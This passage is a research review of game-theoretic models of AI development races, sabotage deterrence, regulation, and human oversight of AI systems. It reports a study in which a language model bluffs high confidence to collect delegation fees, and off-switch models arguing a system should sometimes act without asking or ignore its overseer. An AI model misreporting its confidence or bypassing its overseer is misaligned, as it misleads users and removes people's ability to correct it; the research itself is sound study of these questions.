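Suppose that being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2, and that accelerating alone raises a state's chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent. The higher chance is worth 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2, so the state gains by accelerating only if *c*, what it loses by doing so, is below 2.

If *c* is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: a state gets 6 when both hold back, 7 when it accelerates alone, 5 when both accelerate and 3 when only its rival accelerates. If *c* is 3, it becomes an assurance game. Accelerating alone then brings only 5, so a state that expects its rival to hold back will also hold back and get 6. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium, because a state whose rival accelerates gets 3 by accelerating too and 1 by holding back.

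A large enough risk can therefore make restraint stable, but it does not end a race already under way, because the model assumes that one racing state creates as much danger as two. If the second state to accelerate added more than 2 to the loss, it would do better to hold back even against a racing rival. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption could change the strategies. They also assume that both governments agree on the size of the risk.

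### When a rival's failure ruins you too

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan considers two states that can each deploy AGI. An investor unsure of a project can usually avoid a costly mistake by waiting. Waiting protects the two states less, because a state's rival may make the same mistake and ruin both.

Suppose AGI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe if a state deploys it today. If it is safe, the state that deploys first gains 100 and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, each state loses 200. Deployment costs 10 in either case. The state that deploys first expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 − 10 = −30. If it lets its rival deploy instead, it expects −0.4 × 200 = −80. It therefore deploys, although it expects a loss.

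As it did for competing firms, the loss from failure cancels out of the comparison. If the loss rises to 2,000, the two figures become −750 and −800, and going first is still better by 50.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss. In the example, going first is better than coming second once AGI is worth more than about 17, but it brings an expected gain only above 150. Increasing the loss from failure to 2,000 raises the upper limit from 150 to 1,350, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

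The comparison assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys when the first would have, with the same chance of failure. But Tan also assumes that more research time makes AGI safer, so delay should be valuable if the rival might delay too. Suppose another year of research would raise the chance of safety from 60 to 80 per cent, and the rival is certain to wait that year and then deploy first. A state that waits will lose the race, but its expected loss from a catastrophe is half what it would be if it deployed now.

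| Loss from failure | Deploy now | Wait, and let the rival deploy in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | −30 | −40 |
| 250 | −50 | −50 |
| 2,000 | −750 | −400 |

The size of the catastrophe now matters, because a state would rather lose the race than deploy today if the loss from a catastrophe is above 250. With a loss of 2,000, waiting is better if there is more than a one-in-eight chance that the rival will also wait the year. Tan's result therefore holds only if the rival is almost sure to deploy at once, or if the catastrophe is not very large compared with the prize.

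Tan also considers a case in which the two states' AGIs are not equally safe. If a state believes its own AGI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50, and failure would mean a loss of 200, going first reduces its expected loss by 0.1 × 200 = 20. The more it fears a catastrophe, the more eager it is to deploy first. Tan concludes that a limited accident could speed up a race, since each government might take it as a reason to keep AGI from less careful rivals. But a government that thought its rival was more careful would have a reason to let the rival go first.

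Tan suggests making developers post collateral that they forfeit if they deploy an uncertified system, but between great powers nobody could collect it. Tan also suggests promising the loser a share of the prize. In the first example, that share would have to be about 47 per cent to remove the incentive to deploy too early. The promise would also have to bind the winner, even though the winner in Tan's model dominates the loser completely.

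### Which state takes the gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) lets states wait and learn. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of moving up a level in every period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the top level can deploy without risk. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −*e*, where *e* again stands for enmity.

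A laggard that waits will probably see the leader master the technology and win. If enmity is low, or the laggard's technology is too weak to give it much hope, it accepts defeat. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a version it does not fully understand, and the leader may take more risk in response. In that case, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it then has a better chance of winning without the gamble. So keeping a hostile rival just behind can be more dangerous than letting it catch up.

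The draft also shows that safety research can make a race more dangerous. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If the most powerful version available to each state has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both can wait at first, and deploy only a weaker version if the state behind catches up. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both deploy the powerful version immediately. Research that cuts the chance from 21 to 16 per cent therefore raises the risk that the race ends in disaster from about 4 to about 17 per cent. Further cuts make the race safer again, because the states are already deploying the powerful version. These figures assume that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available. Greater enmity either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged.

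### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the one-move race of Armstrong and colleagues, so the state with the higher score (its capability minus its safety level) no longer wins for certain. How much its lead matters depends on what they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives it a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and an 88 per cent chance when decisiveness is 10. Races are usually more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

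Decisiveness also determines whether states should know each other's capabilities, since that knowledge makes a race less intense when rivals are far apart in capability but more intense when they are close. In one example with high enmity, openness is safer than secrecy if decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous if it is above 6. At 6, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time. This result qualifies an earlier finding by Armstrong and colleagues, who assumed that the best performer always wins.

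The researchers illustrate this with two cases from the Cold War. The first shows how secrecy can prolong a needless race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds. The United States believed it was far behind and built quickly, but by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The second case shows how openness can intensify a close race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed real Soviet progress, and the United States responded by speeding up its own satellite programme. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

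Contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) disagree on the same issue. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states do not know how close their rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage argues that speed itself leads developers to neglect safety and security. The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues supports Kreps's case for openness when luck plays a large part, but not her case for speed.

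### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from trying to dominate through AI. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They compare this with mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear attack would bring a nuclear response. Unlike nuclear retaliation, however, sabotage has to come before the AI project succeeds. They believe the threat of sabotage already exists because AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt.

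The threat of sabotage deters a builder only if the rival would rather carry it out than tolerate the builder's bid. In a simple game with invented payoffs, the builder either holds back, which gives both states 0, or makes a bid. If the rival tolerates the bid, the builder gets 10 and the rival gets −10. If the rival sabotages it, the builder gets −4, and the rival gets −3 because the builder might retaliate. The rival prefers −3 to −10, so its threat is credible and the builder holds back. If retaliation would instead leave the rival with −12, the rival would tolerate the bid and the builder would go ahead.

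Sabotage may also fail. If it stops the bid with probability *q*, and the builder otherwise gets 10, the bid is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 4*q*. The builder holds back only if *q* is above 71 per cent. To stop the bid, the rival has to notice it, be willing to act and succeed. If each of these has a 90 per cent chance, given the ones before it, *q* is 73 per cent and deterrence barely works, but if each has an 80 per cent chance, *q* drops to 51 per cent and deterrence fails.

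Restraint must also protect a builder from attack. In the case where *q* is 73 per cent, a builder that held back but still had more than about a 5 per cent chance of being sabotaged by mistake would do better to make the bid.

The rival therefore has to recognise a bid for dominance, which may look like ordinary commercial development. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so telling them apart would require intrusive access to a state's military and economic secrets. The greater transparency about data centres that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would help, but a state has to agree to it. The threat of sabotage was supposed to work without cooperation, but it still partly depends on it.

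States can also protect their projects from attack. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, discusses hiding or hardening facilities, threatening retaliation, and offering rivals a reason to accept the status quo. He adds that a state may not be able to tell who carried out a covert attack, which makes retaliation difficult. This difficulty makes the saboteur's threat more credible, but it also makes it less risky to attack a project that isn't a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate and to build data centres far from cities. These measures could keep an attack limited, provided that states give up some of the protection of secrecy.

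The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in the collection, doubts that the stakes are as high as the proposal implies. He argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block every nuclear attack. The attacker could not test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably. If Fearon is right, defeat in the race might mean a loss of 2 for the rival rather than 10, and the rival would not accept a loss of 3 to prevent it.

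Mueller replies that deterrence depends on what leaders believe, so a leader who wrongly feared a disarming attack might still act. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, so the case is better evidence of temptation than of willingness to attack. Other critics accept the scheme's aim but not its present design. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a commentary by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that identifies changes the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

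### What makes a mutual limit hold

States could instead agree to hold back. No court can enforce such an agreement, so it holds only if each state expects to do worse by cheating than by complying. How much worse depends on how soon the other state can discover the cheating and respond.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a game in which the states choose again each round until AGI arrives. Suppose complying and cheating have the same payoff until AGI arrives, and *c* is 1. If either state catches the other cheating, both accelerate from then on. Complying has an expected payoff of 6. Cheating has an expected payoff of 7 if AGI arrives before the other state responds and 5 if it arrives afterwards, so a state gains by cheating only if AGI is more likely than not to arrive before the response.

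If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each month, the chance that it has not arrived after six months is 53 per cent. Cheating is then worth 7 − 2 × 0.53 = 5.94, slightly less than compliance. If the response takes seven months, cheating is worth 6.04 and the agreement fails. The table shows the longest delay at which compliance is still better, for this case and for *c* = 1.5, which halves the gain from undetected cheating.

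| Monthly chance that AGI arrives | Longest delay if *c* is 1 | Longest delay if *c* is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 months | 27 months |
| 10% | 6 months | 13 months |
| 20% | 3 months | 6 months |
| 40% | 1 month | 2 months |

The delay includes the time the honest state needs to resume fast development. If inspectors need four months to find a violation and the honest state needs three more to restart, the delay is seven months, which is too long in the 10 per cent case when *c* is 1. A state that had dismantled its data centres and dismissed its engineers might be unable to respond at all. But idle chips and a ready workforce would also help a state that cheats. An agreement therefore works best if states can resume quickly but cannot do so without being detected.

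Real limits would probably need faster detection than the table indicates, because in this game cheating does not make AGI arrive sooner, and a state that cheats keeps no lead once the other responds. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can build up a hidden lead, restraint can likewise depend on a short enough delay. But Abraham and colleagues show that restraint is easier to sustain if steady development earns more than a race while both states wait for AGI.

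In the 2026 draft of his paper, Tan discusses verification but does not include it in the equations. A government with reliable evidence that its rival is years from AGI would have time to put safety first. Near the end of the race, however, a lagging government could learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose, and deploy an unsafe system in response. The lower rows of the table show a similar problem, in which an agreement that is sound when AGI is distant can fail as AGI gets closer.

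Tan would add a share of the prize for the loser. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The leader can stop sharing if the laggard cheats, so neither has to rely on a promise about what the winner will do later. When the rewards of leadership are high, however, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the states is in a middle range.

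Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to set standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military AI recognisable. This could speed up detection, and companies might join to keep access to valuable markets.

### Time to deliberate and the power to stop

In an unrestrained race, each public can stop only its own country's project. If a parliament in Tan's first example votes to wait while the rival deploys, the expected loss rises from 30 to 80. The parliament has time to deliberate only while it believes the rival is not ready to deploy.

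Deterrence by sabotage lets governments stop AI projects in other countries. People affected abroad have no vote in the governments that decide, and even the saboteur's own citizens may learn of a covert operation only afterwards. If the threat works, no state completes a bid for dominance, and everyone gains time. If a state makes a bid anyway, its rivals have to decide whether to sabotage the project before it succeeds, which favours decisions by a small group of officials over open debate.

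A verified agreement gives the public more say, because a legislature can debate the terms before its government signs and later vote to withdraw. But as AGI comes closer, governments may have to respond to a violation within a month or two, including the time needed to restart development. Legislatures would then have to decide in advance what counts as a violation and who may order the response. A cartel would also give companies a part in these decisions.

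Countries outside the race have no move in any of these games, although a disaster would harm them too. In Tan's first example, a planner who counted the losses of both racing states would wait until AGI was worth about 283. If the planner also counted losses of 200 each for three other countries, that threshold would be about 683.

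## Models of developers, users and regulators together

People who distrust an AI product can refuse to use it. Developers then lose sales, and a regulator that depends on fees or public approval may lose support. Models of races between companies or states leave this out because the public is not a player in them. Models that include users can show when refusing to buy is enough to make AI safer and when laws are also needed.

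### Trust, compliance and enforcement

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators as three populations in an evolutionary game. One member of each population takes part in every encounter. The user either trusts an AI system and adopts it or does not adopt it, the developer either follows the safety rules or breaks them, and the regulator either enforces the rules or avoids the effort of doing so.

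The table shows the payoffs when the user adopts the system.

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Follows the rules | Does not enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Breaks the rules | Enforces | −4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Breaks the rules | Does not enforce | −4 | 4 | 4 |

Most of these figures come from the researchers' simulations, but the user's loss of 4 from an unsafe system is an added assumption. The developer gains 4 from a sale, loses 0.5 if it takes precautions and loses 1.5 if it is fined. The regulator gains 4 when a user adopts the system, and loses 0.5 on enforcement and another 0.5 on punishing a violator. If the user stays away, everyone gets 0, minus 0.5 for any precautions by the developer and 0.5 for any enforcement by the regulator.

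Suppose that at first regulators enforce the rules, developers follow them and users adopt the systems. A regulator that stops enforcing earns 4 instead of 3.5, so other regulators copy it. Once no regulator enforces the rules, a developer that breaks them also earns 4 instead of 3.5, and its rivals do the same. Users now lose 4 whenever they adopt a system, so they stop, and everyone ends up with 0. A bigger fine would not help, because no regulator would impose it. If users still gained something from unsafe systems, say 1, they would keep adopting them and developers would keep breaking the rules.

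Governments could reward regulators for catching violators. With a reward of 2, a regulator's payoff from a violator is 5 if it enforces the rules and 4 if it doesn't, while enforcing against a law-abiding developer lowers its payoff by 0.5. Regulators therefore gain from enforcement when more than a third of developers break the rules. Once violations fall below a third, regulators stop enforcing and violations rise again. If users benefit even from unsafe systems, this cycle continues indefinitely, with an average of one third of developers breaking the rules and one third of regulators enforcing them. Doubling the fine would halve average enforcement and leave average violations unchanged. Raising the reward from 2 to 3.5 would halve average violations. But if unsafe systems do users more harm than good, rewards fail in simulations because users stay away, leaving regulators with no violators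 to catch.

Users have more influence if they adopt a system only when its regulator has a record of enforcement. A regulator that stops enforcing then gets a payoff of 0, while one that enforces gets at least 3. Developers comply to avoid the fine and users can safely adopt, so enforcement, compliance and adoption together are now an equilibrium. A market with very few AI users may still fail to reach it, because when all developers are breaking the rules, enforcing benefits the regulator only if more than one in seven users is willing to adopt on this condition.

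Discerning users cannot keep a regulator enforcing if enforcement costs more than the regulator earns from adoption. At a cost of 5, a regulator that enforces loses at least 1 unless it also receives a reward, so it stops enforcing. Users then go without AI, even imperfect AI that would have benefited them. Alalawi and colleagues consider such costs plausible for the most advanced systems, because regulators have to compete with developers for experts and computing power. They recommend that governments pay for this capacity and help the public learn which regulators do their job.

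In the model, regulators receive money only when people adopt AI. This fits a private auditor funded by fees better than a ministry funded by taxes. For a ministry, the pressure to enforce would have to come from voters.

### Media and pledges in place of law

Users who cannot judge regulators might rely on journalists. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) removes the regulator from the game and lets users consult the media. Careful outlets charge for their reporting and, in the main example, classify 90 per cent of developers correctly, while careless outlets are free and do no better than chance.

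A safe developer sells to 90 per cent of the users who follow careful outlets, and an unsafe one sells to 10 per cent of them, a difference of 80 percentage points. If a sale is worth 0.4 and safety costs 0.2, safety is profitable only if more than 62.5 per cent of users follow such outlets. At 62.5 per cent, the extra sales just cover the cost of safety (0.625 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.2).

Users must also decide whether the reporting is worth paying for. Suppose they gain 0.4 from a safe product, lose 0.8 from an unsafe one and pay 0.05 for careful reporting. Paying is their best choice only when between about 30 and 88 per cent of developers are safe. Below that range, they avoid AI altogether. Above it, they skip the reporting and adopt every product, which gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety again.

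The market can therefore cycle or collapse, depending on where it starts. With these payoffs, it cycled when half the developers were safe at the start and collapsed when only 45 per cent were. With somewhat different costs, 39 per cent of about 1.2 million starting points led to collapse. Simulated populations could escape collapse if their members occasionally tried a new strategy at random.

The researchers also give real cases of publicity changing a company's behaviour. In 2024, Google's AI search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick, and Google improved the feature after widespread ridicule. After the news site Vox exposed contract terms that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company, OpenAI removed them. Both companies were famous, and the faults were easy to explain. Journalists would find it harder to expose a subtle flaw in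 a little-known business product.

Voluntary commitments are another possible substitute for law. *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development*, a 2022 paper by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, proposes them as a remedy for over-regulation. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite it for the finding that over-regulation can keep people from adopting valuable AI. One attraction of a voluntary scheme is that a developer whose product carries little risk can decline to join and avoid paying for precautions it doesn't need.

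With the trust game's payoffs, precautions cost 0.5 and a sale is worth 4, so a developer gains by making and keeping a pledge if this raises its chance of a sale by more than 12.5 percentage points. But it could also make the pledge and break it. If it would forfeit 1.5 when caught, it keeps the pledge only if the chance of being caught is above one third. Someone therefore still has to inspect, and an inspector is tempted to save money, like the regulator in the trust game.

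Media coverage can replace law where customers bear the harm, the reporting is cheap and accurate, and enough customers follow it. Pledges can replace law where buyers reward companies that make them and inspectors catch those that cheat. Neither does much to protect people who never chose the product. A bank satisfied with its loan-screening system has little reason to drop it for treating some applicants unfairly, unless the applicants can harm the bank's reputation or a law protects them. The media model leaves out harms of this kind, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

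### Who pays for safety in the supply chain

Many people use AI through a firm that builds its product on another company's model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers one language model provider and several competing firms that pay to use its model. The provider first invests in safety training and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. If a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. The provider bears none of it directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

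Suppose each of ten firms wants the level of safety it could get from 8 units of its own training data. If the provider supplies *n* units, each firm needs only √*n* fewer units of its own, because the provider's general data suit the firm's needs less well. All units cost the same. The total cost to the provider and the firms is lowest when the provider supplies 25 units, which saves each firm 5. But if the provider can collect only half of the firms' savings in fees, its profit is highest at about 6 units, which save each firm only 2.5. Together, the provider and the firms then pay for about 61 units instead of 55.

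The provider underinvests because it bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. The firms would gain if they jointly paid it to do more, but each negotiates separately. Customers in this example get the same level of safety either way, because the firms make up the difference. The provider's underinvestment can make the final product less safe only if the firms add no training of their own.

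The firms, by contrast, generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, but the industry gains nothing when customers switch between firms. If the ten firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a given reduction in accident costs is worth four times as much to the firm that achieves it as to the industry.

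The ten firms may still spend too little on safety training from the public's point of view. Tsoy's formulas imply that they do if customers suffer uncompensated harm greater than about 8 per cent of the firms' accident losses, even when only the interests of the firms and their customers count. This assumes that safety training reduces both kinds of loss at the same rate. Harm to outsiders would strengthen the case for spending more.

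Governments can intervene at several points, with different effects in the model.

| Intervention | Effect on the safety of the final product | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for the firms' products | Rises if the standard is above the level that firms already choose | Firms may stop using AI if the standard is too strict |
| Minimum standard for the provider's model | Rises only if the provider's training alone brings products above the level that firms already choose | The provider may leave the market if the standard is too strict |
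| Higher fines for accidents | Rises, if training can prevent most of the accidents | Lower profits may slow adoption |
| Subsidies for safety training | Rises if they go to the firms, or to the provider when the firms do no training | They cost public money |
| Moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider | Does not change | The provider passes the cost on through higher fees |

In the ten-firm example, requiring the provider to supply 25 units would save the industry money without changing how safe the products are. The requirement would have to exceed 64 units to make them safer, since √64 is 8.

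Tsoy finds no case in which a minimum standard reduces safety, although in an earlier model that he cites, with one provider and one firm, a weak rule could backfire. His results assume perfect enforcement, but in the trust game enforcement breaks down when regulators gain nothing from it. He leaves out catastrophic risks, so the results apply to everyday failures such as bad advice and offensive language.

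### Competition between imperfect advisers

Users might also protect themselves by consulting several AI systems. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove that a user can sometimes do nearly as well with several misaligned advisers as with one that fully shares her goals.

In one example, a doctor consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and prescribing the right drug is worth 1 to the doctor and the wrong one 0. Each company cares about the patient as much as the doctor does, but also gains 0.4 if she prescribes its own drug and loses 0.4 if she prescribes its rival's. These biases cancel, so the average of the companies' payoffs equals the doctor's payoff.

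Suppose their advice leads the doctor to the right drug 80 per cent of the time. The companies' payoffs then add up to 1.6. If either company switched to completely honest advice, the doctor would always choose correctly, and the payoffs would add up to 2. At least one company would gain from this and could make the switch on its own, so the original arrangement is not an equilibrium. The same is true of any other arrangement that leaves the doctor worse off than honest advice would.

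The result assumes that some weighted average of the providers' goals is close to the user's. If the two differ by at most ε after adding a constant, the user loses at most 2ε compared with a fully aligned adviser. Averaging cannot remove a bias that all providers share. If both companies gained 0.4 whenever the doctor prescribed any branded drug instead of a cheap generic, ε would be 0.2 and she could lose up to 0.4 under the theorem. If the generic were better for the patient by 0.3, both companies would prefer that she not find out.

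The doctor also has to recognise honest advice. Collina and colleagues assume that providers fix their systems' behaviour in advance and that the user knows how each one behaves, for instance from experience. The simplest version of the theorem requires that a single honest adviser could lead her to the best decision. This last condition is unnecessary if she tests every provider and then keeps only the best one. The argument could still fail if companies agreed to mislead her together, because it covers only what each company would gain by changing its behaviour alone.

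The researchers tested whether suitable averages exist by rewording one prompt in 100 ways and having a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios with each version. A weighted mixture of the answers matched those from the original prompt better than any single version did. This was an easy test, because all the versions had the same target and their errors were likely to cancel out. In a harder test using opinion polls, a mixture of different models' answers also came closer to people's answers than any single model did across a wide range of questions. These tests support the assumption about goals, but they do not show that real companies compete as the theorem requires.

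Even when this kind of competition works, it produces direct alignment but not social alignment. If the doctor cares only about her own patients, competing advisers will help her prescribe antibiotics that breed resistance, which harms other people.

### An agent paid for winning work

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. The user can also do the task herself, which takes more effort but always works. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence before she decides whether to delegate.

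Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to a user, she values the effort of doing it herself at 6, and an AI agent charges a fee of 2. The agent succeeds at 90 per cent of easy tasks and 30 per cent of hard ones. Doing a task herself therefore earns her 4, while delegating earns her an average of 7 on an easy task and 1 on a hard one. If 70 per cent of tasks are easy and the agent reports its confidence honestly, she delegates only the easy ones and earns 6.1 on average, a gain of 2.1 over working alone. If the agent always reports high confidence, her best option is to delegate everything, which earns her 5.2 on average and reduces that gain by 43 per cent. Knowing that the agent always reports high confidence doesn't help her, because she still can't tell which tasks are hard.

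A reputation for honesty doesn't stop agents from bluffing. If users believed that agents always reported honestly, they would blame any failure after a confident report on bad luck. An agent could then bluff on a hard task, collect the fee and lose no trust. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium in their two-round game. The prospect of losing future work restrains an agent only when its reputation is weak enough for a failure to damage it. Even if one failure would cost it the next fee, an agent with a 70 per cent chance of failing each hard task bluffs on all of them when that fee is worth less than about 1.4 times the present one. If the next fee is worth more, the agent bluffs on only some of them.

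The researchers put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task. The model reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chances, it was overconfident by about 10 percentage points outside the game, and the game's incentives raised this to 19. When it reported at least 90 per cent confidence, 87 per cent of its answers were correct outside the game and 74 per cent within it.

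The researchers calculated that a user who took the reports at face value in the simpler tasks would lose 68 per cent of the possible gain from delegation. A user who knew exactly how the agent misreported could recover only 29 per cent of that loss. The experiment tested a single model in a game about fees, so it shows how such incentives can affect reports but not how commonly commercial agents respond to them.

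Competition among such agents would not necessarily protect the user. They would all be biased towards delegation, and no weighted average of their payoffs would reflect her interest in doing a hard task herself, so the central assumption of Collina and colleagues fails. An agent might expose a rival's false claims to win the work, but none would gain by advising her to use no agent at all. An independent tester that earned nothing from delegation could give her that advice.

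### When users have power

Users have power over developers when they can observe a product's quality, switch providers and withhold their trust, all of which are harder than they sound. In the confidence game, the user learns how well the agent performs only by delegating to it, so if she refuses, she is protected from a failure but doesn't find out how well it would have performed. Quality would be even harder to observe if users gave high ratings to answers that weaken their own judgement.

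Being able to switch providers lowers prices more reliably than it improves safety. In Tsoy's model, firms that can choose among several providers can negotiate lower fees, but nobody's spending on safety changes. In the model of Collina and colleagues, by contrast, choice improves the advice the user gets, because providers have different biases and the user can compare how their systems behave.

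A minority of users who withhold trust can sometimes protect everyone else. Suppose some users in the trust game are discerning, meaning they adopt AI only under a regulator that enforces the rules, and the rest adopt it regardless. With the payoffs in the table, the regulator gains by enforcing if more than a quarter of users are discerning, even when every developer is breaking the rules. But a single user has almost no effect on whether the share exceeds a quarter, so she may leave the checking to others. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which defines trust as checking less often, finds that AI companies can shift more and more risk onto users who trust them fully.

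Users also need a tolerable alternative to the product. An employee whose manager has chosen the system may have none. In the example of the confidence game, suppose the user gets out of practice and the effort of doing a task herself rises from 6 to 9.5. Working alone then brings her only 0.5, while delegating brings her 1 even on a task she knows is hard for the agent, so she prefers to delegate. The agent no longer has to convince her of anything, because she can no longer discipline it by refusing. Models that hold users' alternatives fixed cannot show how this loss of power develops. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists a related question for future research, which is how firms, users and regulators together affect the concentration of power.

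## Models of a person overseeing an AI system

Oversight is a person's power to inspect, correct or stop what an AI system does. A user who has delegated a task can still prevent a mistake if she can stop the system in time. Oversight depends on the system as well as the person, because a capable system may be able to act without waiting for her. Several game-theoretic models show when a system serves its own goals better by deferring, or letting her decide.

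### The off-switch game

Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that this reason can disappear if the system aims to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is.

"The Off-Switch Game" models a person overseeing an AI system that has one possible action. The system can take the action at once, switch itself off, or tell the person what it plans and let her decide. Both players receive the same payoff, which is the value of the action to her if it goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. She knows that value, while the system has only an estimate.

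Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields an expected 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off yields 0. A person who never errs would allow the action when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −20, so deferring to her yields an expected 0.8 × 10 = 8. The system gains 4 by deferring instead of acting at once, which is the expected loss she prevents.

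This gain comes from the information in her decision. If random power cuts stopped the system half the time, waiting would yield only 2, because a power cut is as likely to block a good action as a harmful one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who never errs is never worse for the system than its other options, and is strictly better when the system thinks the action could turn out either good or harmful. A system that is certain whether the action is good gains nothing by deferring, and does worse by deferring if the person might err.

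If the overseer makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, deferring yields 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 8 − 12*e*, which is more than 4 only while *e* is below one third. This limit depends heavily on how confident the system is that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Best payoff without deferring | Payoff from deferring | Highest error rate at which the system defers |
|---|---|---|---|
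| 0.6 | 0 (switch off) | 6 − 14*e* | 43% |
| 0.8 | 4 (act) | 8 − 12*e* | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 (act) | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 0.98 | 9.4 (act) | 9.8 − 10.2*e* | 4% |

A system should sometimes ignore the person overseeing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the child cannot judge when to stop it, so giving her an off switch would make the journey more dangerous.

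A model with a fixed error rate is less realistic than one in which the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the more realistic model, if the system's estimate of an action's value to her follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the system should defer to her when σ² × *R* exceeds |μ| × *C*, where *R* measures how steeply her chance of approving the action rises with its value and *C* is the chance that she overrules the system's best guess. The system has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain and when her approval closely tracks what is good for her.

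A designer could therefore make a system defer more by making it less confident than the evidence warrants, but this leads to worse results on average. Suppose an action has a 98 per cent chance of being good, the designer makes the system estimate that chance at 80 per cent, and the person errs 10 per cent of the time. The system defers to her, and the result is worth 8.78 on average, compared with 9.4 if it had acted without deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows when the system has more actions to choose from.

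The game also assumes that asking has no downside. At 98 per cent confidence, asking even a faultless person adds only 0.4, so a small drawback to interrupting her would make the system act alone. The system would also have less reason to wait for her decision if it could learn what she wants another way.

### When the system has private information

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game of incomplete information, in which the action has a random value that only the person sees. In practice, the system often has information that she lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) allow both players private information and find that a system with exactly the person's goals may still act without asking her, even if she reasons perfectly.

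In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI system knows whether it has legacy or modern code for the job. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the system always asks and cannot say which code it has, she refuses on version 1.0, where running the code would lose 1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it would gain 2. The average payoff is 1. If the system instead runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. A rule that it must always ask would therefore lower the average payoff by 0.75.

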